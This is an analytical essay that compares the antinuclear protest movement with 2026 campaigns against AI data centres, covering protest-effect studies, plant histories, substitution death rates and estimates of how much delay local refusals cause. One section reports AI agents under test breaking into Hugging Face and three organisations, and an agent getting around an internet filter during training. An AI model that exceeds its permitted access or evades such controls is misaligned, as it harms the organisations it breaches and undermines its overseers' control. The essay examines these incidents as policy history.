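- **Direct effect:** protest changes policy by itself.
- **Indirect effect:** protest wins over politicians or the public, who later bring about a change in policy.
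- **Joint effect:** protest works only when politicians, the public or both support the cause at the same time.

He found that the movements had little effect, if any. To have an effect, they seemed to need protest, political allies and favourable public opinion all at once. He had expected the antinuclear movement to have an easier task than the peace movement, which was trying to change foreign policy, and a harder one than the environmental movement, whose aims were less controversial.

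This is a warning to anyone who thinks large protests are enough. But Giugni measured policy by government spending, which is a poor measure of what happened at Shoreham or Seabrook. Suffolk County's refusal to plan an evacuation did not change the federal budget, and neither did New Hampshire's ban on charging customers for unfinished plants. *Does Protest Turnout Affect Regulatory Policy* (2019) instead uses the NRC's budget, which is ambiguous because the agency could spend extra money on either stricter inspections or faster licensing.

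The period Giugni studied also makes the campaigns' effect hard to measure. His data cover only 21 years and begin in 1975, when orders had already collapsed. In his figures, antinuclear protests rose steeply from 1976 to 1979 and then fell to a very low level, partly because the industry was collapsing and there was less to protest against. Successful campaigns can therefore look ineffective in the data, since there were few protests in the years when utilities cancelled many reactors.

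For his 2004 book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, Giugni counted American protests using only reports in the New York Times, so a small blockade in Indiana was much less likely to be counted than a large one in New England. *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, by Giugni and Yamasaki, later re-examined the book's data with a method that looks for combinations of causes, but the data still left out protests that the newspaper hadn't reported.

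A review of *Social Protest and Policy Change* points out that the events that bring out protesters also push governments to act. If a reactor goes far over budget, people might march in May and the utility commission might refuse a price rise in June. The overrun could have caused both, even though the march came first. To separate the march's effect from the overrun's, a researcher would need similar overruns at plants where nobody marched.

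### France and the question of ownership

France had large antinuclear protests too, yet its nuclear programme kept growing. When Delmas and Heiman wrote, only two French plants had been cancelled, and reactors supplied more than 75 per cent of the country's electricity. The state owned the utility, Électricité de France, which might suggest that American campaigners succeeded because their opponents were private companies.

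Political access may explain the difference just as well. The French government announced its big nuclear expansion in 1974 without a public or parliamentary debate. Ministers and technical experts made the decisions, members of parliament usually followed their party, and judges gave opponents almost no help. American opponents could turn to Congress, the courts, the states and the NRC.

Delmas and Heiman explain the American side with a simple model in which policies lie on a line from very pro-nuclear to very antinuclear. Congress tolerates any policy within a certain stretch of the line, so a court can move policy anywhere within that stretch without being overruled. In the 1970s the stretch shifted towards the antinuclear end as public opinion changed, and it widened because Congress was divided. Judges could then move policy further, which encouraged opponents to sue. Lenders wanted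 a higher return because of the uncertainty.

The model shows how access could have mattered, but France and the United States differed in both access and ownership, so it cannot separate the two. Other builders help to fill the gaps:

| | Opponents had many official ways to object | Opponents had few |
|---|---|---|
| **Public owner** | Tennessee Valley Authority and the Washington agency: cancelled many reactors | Électricité de France: cancelled very few |
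| **Private owner** | American investor-owned utilities: cancelled many | Japan's regional utilities: kept opening reactors through the 1980s and 1990s |

The Tennessee Valley Authority cancelled eight reactors between 1982 and 1984, and the Washington agency defaulted, even though both were publicly owned. Japan's utilities were privately owned and still built reactors. In this small comparison, access and government support mattered more than who owned the plant. The comparison is imperfect because the American public builders also faced weak demand and high interest rates, and Japanese opponents could sometimes block a site by refusing to give up land or fishing rights.

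Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared four democracies by how open each political system was to outsiders and how well its government could carry out its plans. Opponents could obstruct the nuclear programme in the United States, which was open but weak at carrying out plans, and in West Germany, which was closed and weak. They could do little in France, which was closed and strong. Sweden, which was open and strong, held a referendum in 1980 and decided to phase nuclear power out eventually.

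The pattern is persuasive, but Kitschelt had only one country for each of the four combinations, so any other peculiarity of France could explain the French result. He considered one rival explanation, that France protected nuclear power because it had no strong oil industry. He rejected it because West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

Kitschelt also warns against giving the courts too much credit. When he wrote, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Opponents used the courts mainly to gain time. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* similarly describes German, Swiss and Swedish opponents using official channels to delay reactors, while equally widespread protest in France achieved less.

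Later studies looked at more countries. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers 18 countries before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and finds that the results depended on public opinion, divisions among leaders, political institutions and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which of these factors mattered varied with what the movement was asking for. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

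Even in France, opponents could stop a plant with the right ally. After fierce protests at Plogoff, in Brittany, François Mitterrand promised to cancel the plant planned there, and did so after winning the presidency in 1981. But he kept most of the nuclear programme going.

### Where the campaigns probably made a difference

The argument that campaigners took credit for an existing decline is strong at the national level. Orders fell too early for the occupations to have caused the drop, and costs also rose in France, West Germany and Britain without an accident like Three Mile Island. The campaigners also lost most of their formal cases.

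There is better evidence from individual plants that campaigns had an effect in combination with accidents and weak finances. Shoreham is the clearest example. Without the Three Mile Island accident, Suffolk County would have had a much smaller role in emergency planning to refuse, and without the county's refusal, LILCO would probably have been selling power from the plant by 1986. A richer company might have waited for its licence and kept the plant.

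It is less clear that the campaigns caused the cancellation of the second Seabrook reactor. New Hampshire's 1979 law made the reactor harder to finance, but the company building it was so small that it might have cancelled the project anyway, perhaps a year or two later and after spending more.

If a plant closed only because of an accident, a refusal and a shortage of money together, each was necessary at that plant, and assigning each a percentage of the closure makes little sense. But campaigners elsewhere cannot expect a refusal alone to have the same result.

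### The AI training pauses of 2026

AI advocates already face a similar problem in working out what their campaigns caused. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

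On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

OpenAI announced another, broader pause in September, which news agencies linked to different incidents. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an agent that had got around an internet filter during training. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

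Campaigners had been demanding a pause for years, so some will want to claim these. The table shows what evidence would favour each explanation.

| Main cause | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | The company stops the affected work within days and restarts after fixing the fault | It knew about the fault for months and acted only after bad publicity |
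| Employees | Dated complaints, refusals to work or threats to resign before the decision | Staff learned of the pause after managers had decided on it |
| Government | Officials asked for the pause, or managers discussed an investigation when deciding | Officials first contacted the company afterwards |
| Outside campaigners | Managers, investors or customers cited their demands before the decision | The pause left out what campaigners wanted and ended as soon as engineers were satisfied |

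The public evidence mostly points to the break-ins, rather than the protests, as the cause of the pauses. Two companies paused work within weeks of discovering or disclosing break-ins, after years of protest had produced no similar pause. They stopped particular kinds of training for a limited time, which looks more like a repair than the general halt PauseAI wants. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

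An earlier promise does not explain Anthropic's decision very well either. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It still paused some work that summer.

Government pressure is harder to rule out. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had started investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An official confirmed the investigation only on 30 September, so a timeline of public announcements would make it look too late to have caused the August pauses. Such a timeline would also be misleading about pressure from employees, who usually complain in private long before anyone resigns.

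Anthropic's break-ins could help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the danger itself, because the faulty security tests dated back to April. If managers knew about the break-ins in the spring and acted only after OpenAI's incident became news, publicity probably mattered more than the danger. If they found out in July and stopped the work immediately, the incidents are probably enough to explain their decision. Congressional investigators could settle this by asking for dated incident reports, messages among managers and records of contacts with officials.

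Researchers could also compare companies. A developer that had a similar break-in but faced few protesters would show what an incident can do without much protest. Google DeepMind faced a hunger strike in 2025 and kept training models. This suggests that protest without an incident does little, although one small protest is weak evidence.

Campaigners may still have influenced the pauses in ways these records would not show. They had spent years warning that AI agents might escape control, and some managers may have recognised the danger sooner because of those warnings. Researchers might find this out by interviewing managers about what they had read and whom they had consulted. They should do so soon, before the people involved settle on a convenient account of what happened.

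### Three Mile Island as a model for AI warning shots

Some AI governance researchers hope that a visible but limited accident, or "warning shot", will persuade the public to demand stronger rules. One essay examines Three Mile Island as a model for this and attaches a probability to each lesson:

| Lesson for AI | Author's confidence |
|---|---|
| A warning shot can change public opinion quickly and strongly | 95% |
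| Earlier discussion, media coverage and distrust of those responsible matter more than the size of the accident | 90% |
| Advocates are much more likely to benefit if they belong to a broad coalition | 85% |
| New laws will probably be ineffective by default | 80% |
| Confusion about the technology may hide a threat at first but increase fear once people notice it | 50% |

These numbers sound more precise than they are. The author spent about 50 hours on the work, studied one main case, and admits that the probabilities are based more on prior beliefs than on the history.

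The lesson about coalitions has the strongest support from evidence elsewhere. People in every country heard about Three Mile Island, but France kept building reactors because their opponents had few powerful allies. Giugni's results also support this lesson. The first lesson looks sound too, though American support for reactors recovered within months, so advocates may not have long to use a change in public mood.

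There is much weaker evidence for the lesson about the size of an accident. An explosion at a test reactor in Idaho killed three people in 1961 and attracted far less attention than Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. But the Idaho reactor was a small military one in a remote desert, and no large population had to wonder whether to leave home. The comparison therefore doesn't show that films and press coverage matter more than the danger people think they are in.

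The essay suggests that companies may respond better than legislators because they understand the technology. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants. Each utility had a strong reason to take the inspections seriously, because another accident anywhere could have damaged them all. AI companies share that risk to some extent, but unlike the utilities, they also compete with one another.

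The biggest difference is the state of the industry when the accident happens. In 1979 utilities had too many power stations, expensive debts and almost no new orders, so many already wanted to get out of projects they regretted. AI companies in 2026 cannot build data centres fast enough and have investors willing to pay for more. They would badly want to continue after an accident, so any pause would probably be short unless advocates had a specific rule ready and allies who could get it passed while people were still worried.

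## Checking whether a stopped project slows the technology

After PG&E gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, it opened two much larger ones at Diablo Canyon. The campaign saved Bodega Head but mostly delayed nuclear power in California rather than preventing it.

A campaign against a project can have four results, and AI advocates disagree about which one they want.

| Result | Example from the reactor campaigns | Who wants it for AI |
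|---|---|---|
| One project stopped | Shoreham never sold any power | Residents near a proposed data centre |
| A project moved | PG&E left Bodega Head and built at Diablo Canyon | Nobody in particular, though it satisfies the first site's neighbours |
| The whole technology slowed | Opponents probably contributed to some cancellations, but new orders had already dried up | PauseAI and supporters of a national moratorium |
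| The technology made safer | Regulators set rules for emergency cooling after intervenors raised the problem | Groups that want compulsory audits, tests or licences |

A campaign can achieve one of these without the others. Blocking a data centre in one town does not change how the company tests its models. If a company accepts outside audits, it may even find it easier to get its next data centre approved, which would work against slowing AI down.

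### What utilities used instead of reactors

A utility without a new reactor could burn more coal, oil or gas, buy power from a neighbour, or help its customers use less. Economists call this substitution. Its effect on health depends mostly on what the utility chose:

**Extra deaths a year = electricity replaced × (deaths per unit from the substitute − deaths per unit from nuclear power)**

AI Impacts takes its death rates from Our World in Data, which counts deaths from both accidents and air pollution. For each terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), coal causes about 25 deaths, natural gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. At an average of 65 per cent of full power, Shoreham would have produced about 4.7 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, coal power in its place would have killed about 117 people a year, and gas about 14. Long Island's power stations burned mostly oil at the time, which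 has a death rate between those of coal and gas.

In a 2023 calculation for AI Impacts, Heninger supposed that a fifth of all American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from new reactors instead of fossil fuels.

| Yearly benefit | If reactors replaced coal | If reactors replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |
| Climate damage avoided, at $51 per ton of carbon dioxide | About $30 billion | About $20 billion |
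| Saving on electricity | About $16 billion | Very little |

The saving depends on reactors becoming much cheaper under different regulation. Heninger started from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, 80 per cent of it for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, so matching it would bring the cost down to:

($150 × 0.2) + ($150 × 0.8 ÷ 4) = $60

This estimates what cheap reactors could do, but campaigners caused only part of reactors' high price. The coal column is also an extreme case. Coal supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2022, so the new reactors would have to replace all of the coal and none of the gas.

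The death rate for coal has fallen a lot too. In a 2023 Science paper, Lucas Henneman and colleagues linked soot from coal plants to about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans in the early 2000s, but about 1,600 in 2020. By then many plants had closed or installed better filters. So the AI Impacts figure is plausible for the years when the cancelled reactors would have been running, but much too high for a reactor that opens today.

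The German government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate how the system would have run if those reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

AI Impacts reports their yearly figures as $1.6 billion in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, so its net loss was about $3.2 billion a year, not counting the deaths.

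The German reactors were already built and paid for, so keeping them open was cheap. The German result is therefore a good guide to Shoreham, which LILCO had finished, but not to Marble Hill, whose owner would have had to spend much more before it produced any electricity. Some of the unfinished American reactors might not have been worth completing, even after counting the deaths from coal burned in their place.

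### The reply from nuclear power's opponents

The Sierra Club is still "unequivocally opposed" to nuclear energy, according to a statement quoted in *The axis of US decline* (Pethokoukis, 2026). The group cites three serious disasters in less than 60 years. An average death rate can make a technology look safe if its worst accident hasn't happened yet.

How much this matters depends on what replaces nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people. It would take about six such accidents a year to kill as many people as coal does in Heninger's example. But a 1965 update for larger reactors, which the commission did not publish at the time, gave estimates as high as 45,000 deaths. One accident of that size every 22 years would cancel out the lives saved by replacing gas. Opponents had a reasonable case if they believed the higher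 number and expected utilities to burn gas, but not if they expected utilities to burn coal.

The death rates also leave out any harm from nuclear waste in the distant future. AI Impacts points out that there is not much waste, but it stays dangerous for a very long time, and the United States still has no permanent place to store it.

Opponents today talk at least as much about cost. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, new American reactors are unlikely to supply much power before 2035 and will raise bills long before that, because utilities can charge customers during construction. Seabrook's opponents complained about such charges in 1978.

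They also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. In the 1970s the energy analyst Amory Lovins said that Americans could save electricity more cheaply than reactors could produce it. Opponents can now make a similar argument for wind power. In 2020 the investment bank Lazard, quoted by AI Impacts, estimated that new nuclear power cost $129–198 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $26–54. At the midpoints, the same money buys about four times as much electricity from wind, although turbines produce it only when the wind blows.

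This is a good argument against ordering a reactor now. It is less convincing for the 1980s, when wind power was expensive and a utility that cancelled a reactor did not have to spend the savings on efficiency. Consumers Power, for example, converted its Midland plant to gas.

### Where a refused data centre goes

Utilities usually turned to another fuel when a reactor project was stopped, but a developer whose data centre is stopped will probably try to build another one.

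Data centres went from using 5 per cent of Irish electricity to 23 per cent in about ten years, despite local opposition and a pause on grid connections, according to an article co-written by Social Change Lab and republished by ZNetwork. In 2018 Apple abandoned a $1 billion data centre at Athenry after objectors fought its approval to the Supreme Court. The government then changed the law so that large applications could bypass local councils. In 2021 the grid operator stopped connecting data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts, and that pause lasted until December 2025.

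In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, and the council approved it that December. Then a party that opposed the project won control of the council, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022. The Netherlands has since limited data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites, so Meta could not simply move the project to another Dutch town, but it could still build abroad. It had announced a data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain in March 2022, though it may have planned to build both.

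Energy companies have adapted to defeats similarly. In the 1970s Congress cut off finance for two projects to import Soviet gas, and the industry put more effort into producing gas at home, according to National Law Review's *The Pressure to Build Data Centers—and the Growing Pushback* (2026). Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* notes that most fossil fuel development continued after opponents defeated the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

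For local refusals to reduce the total amount of computing power, four things would have to be true:

1. The developer would really have built the data centre.
2. It can't soon find another site with enough electricity.
3. No rival uses the electricity and chips that it gives up.
4. State or foreign governments do not offer it a way around the refusal.

Many proposals fail the first test. Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 megawatts, nearly three times the most its customers had ever used at once. Requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts once developers had to pay for a study. Developers then signed contracts under the utility's new terms for only 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original requests. Projects that reach a public hearing are probably more serious than the average request, but many would have failed even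 without opposition.

Data center sites with electricity are scarce. In Virginia and parts of the South and Midwest, developers may have to wait until 2032 for a grid connection, according to Observer's *As Data Center Opposition Grows, America Needs a Better Blueprint* (2026). A company that loses a site with power could lose years. But other developers are waiting for the same power, so if that company drops out, one of them may get connected sooner, leaving total data center capacity about the same.

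This is a good reason for neighbouring places to refuse together. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wants an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee, Georgia, Florida and both Carolinas (Smith, *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush*). A developer turned away from one of these states could not then move to another. It could still go abroad, where it might face less opposition. Public First's polling slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), describe such heavy opposition as "uniquely American" for now, although other countries have determined opponents too, as in Zeewolde.

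Some governments are also helping developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that West Virginia cut local zoning powers over data centres in 2025. In Michigan, a developer and several landowners sued Saline Township after it resisted a data centre. The township's lawyers warned that the developer could probably get around local zoning by working with the University of Michigan (Fortune, 2026).

### How much delay the refusals could cause

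Local opposition ended about 20 projects worth over $40 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Heatmap count that City Journal quotes. At that rate, it would end about $160 billion worth of projects a year. Pethokoukis cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the four largest builders will spend $5.3 trillion from 2025 to 2030, or about $880 billion a year. As a rough estimate, the refusals would remove about 18 per cent of that spending if every project was real and none moved elsewhere. If only a fifth were real, as in Ohio, they would remove 3 or 4 per cent.

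Better algorithms could make up for some of this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued and nothing else changed, the delay would be:

**Delay in months = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ share of computing power left)**

| Computing power left | Delay |
|---|---|
| 97% | Under two weeks |
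| 82% | About 2 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 10% | About 27 months |

If refusals continued all year at the rate of early 2026, they might delay AI by two to ten weeks. This estimate is probably too high, because some projects will move. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a severe shortage would also slow the development of algorithms. The spending forecast also covers only four companies and includes buildings outside the United States. The calculation is too crude to settle the question, but it suggests that opponents would have to block a much larger share of construction to delay AI by even a year.

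Moving a data centre can also make its pollution worse. One that uses a steady 100 megawatts needs about 0.88 terawatt-hours a year. If it moves from a place that burns gas to one that burns coal, the AI Impacts rates imply about 19 more deaths a year. That estimate may be too high for a modern coal plant, but environmental campaigners should still find out where the developer is likely to build instead.

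### Would opponents accept a cleaner site?

In 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 participants to test which of 11 complaints about AI make people want to act. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and the risk of human extinction was the weakest. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked well below environmental harm. Anger was more closely linked to action than fear was.

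These results are useful, but the published summary doesn't include how large the differences were. A "predictor" may only reflect that people who already care about the environment are more willing to protest, whatever argument they hear. The article is also partly an appeal to climate funders to support campaigns against data centres.

An earlier test supports the same conclusion about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting activism. They found that people worried more about AI when they heard about nearer harms, including lost jobs and damage to mental health. Talking about jobs may therefore get people's attention but do little to get them to a meeting.

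Opponents of data centres give similar reasons. *In defense of data centers* (Lind, 2026) cites a Gallup survey from May 2026 in which half of those who opposed a data centre in their area mentioned water, energy or other environmental effects, and 20 per cent mentioned higher costs. Only 4 per cent said they were scared of AI or did not trust it.

Opposition to data centres has also grown without a matching rise in fear of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026 and found that 61 per cent opposed a data centre near their home, 12 points more than four months earlier. The share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39 per cent.

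A developer might satisfy many of these people by changing the building. The Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters that modern data centres recycle their cooling water. Afterwards 37 per cent said they were more supportive and 6 per cent less. But the pollsters gave only the developers' side, and someone who feels "more supportive" may still vote no. A better example comes from Uruguay, where campaigners went to court and learned that Google planned to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. After Google made the project smaller and agreed not to cool it with water, it went ahead without anyone having asked the company to change its AI models.

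Other opponents would be harder to satisfy. More than 3,700 people filed protests with the state against the Stratos project in Utah, even though its developers said it would generate its own electricity and use less water than the ranching it replaced. According to a reader's letter published by Talking Points Memo, many rural communities that are fighting data centres previously fought wind and solar farms, so they may object to any large company that wants to change how they use their land. These communities would be reliable allies against a data centre, but they have no particular reason to care about the AI models it runs.

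A campaign built on water and bills is therefore unlikely to address model safety unless someone brings it up. The public seems somewhat open to hearing about it. In the Annenberg survey, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a larger share than opposed a local data centre. Conservative and liberal focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) both responded well to a message that began with jobs and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with catastrophe. But nobody tested whether the message would lead them to turn down a cleaner data centre.

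The national moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez links data centres to AI regulation more directly. It would halt construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, and a developer could not avoid it by recycling water or moving to another state. The AI Now Institute's *Protect Constituents from AI Harms* similarly advises state legislators to regulate AI and data centres together. Local campaigners can work with advocates of such laws, but a single town has very little power to demand one in return for a building permit.

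### Critics who see the antinuclear movement again

Several commentators argued in 2026 that opponents of data centres were repeating the antinuclear movement's mistake. *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by former Trump aide Alex Pfeiffer, makes the most direct comparison. The Clamshell Alliance failed to stop the Seabrook reactor, which now supplies nearly 8 per cent of New England's electricity. But Pfeiffer says the movement "won the war", because utilities stopped ordering reactors and the United States lost the expertise to build them.

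An essay on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (2026), blames "raw emotion" for the campaigns against both nuclear power and data centres. City Journal says that protesters failed to stop railways, cars and airports, and that nuclear power was the one exception. It predicts that money will leave any town that rejects data centres and go "where it is welcome".

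These critics overstate the protesters' effect, since utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first occupation at Seabrook. Pethokoukis presents a timeline of what might have happened if the country had built a thousand reactors by 2000. It isn't evidence of any harm the campaigns did, because Anthropic's chatbot Claude produced it in response to a request for an optimistic timeline.

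Pfeiffer's point about lost skills is much better. Suppliers closed and experienced workers left, and when a utility later built two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, they were years late and billions of dollars over budget. A long national halt to data centre construction might do similar damage, but a one-year pause in one state would not, because the same builders could keep working elsewhere.

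Supporters of a moratorium say they need the time to make decisions. Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* lists three: whether to keep giving data centres tax breaks, who should pay for the power and water equipment they need, and how the public should take part in choosing sites. All three could be settled in a year or so. None concerns the safety of AI models, so a pause for these purposes could achieve its aims without changing the models.

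The two sides also disagree about what the country loses by waiting. When a utility gave up a reactor and burned coal instead, the pollution killed people, and researchers can estimate how many. It is much harder to estimate what a delayed AI model would have done. It might have helped to find a new drug or helped someone break into a hospital's computers, and critics who count only the first possibility will always find that delay is a mistake.

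In *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, Meigs compares AI's critics with the German Greens but admits that the critics have stronger arguments in some ways, because AI carries risks that need serious study. He thinks the country can manage those risks much as the nuclear industry solved its safety problems. But the nuclear industry did that under a federal regulator that could refuse to let a company run its reactor, and Meigs does not propose such a regulator for AI.
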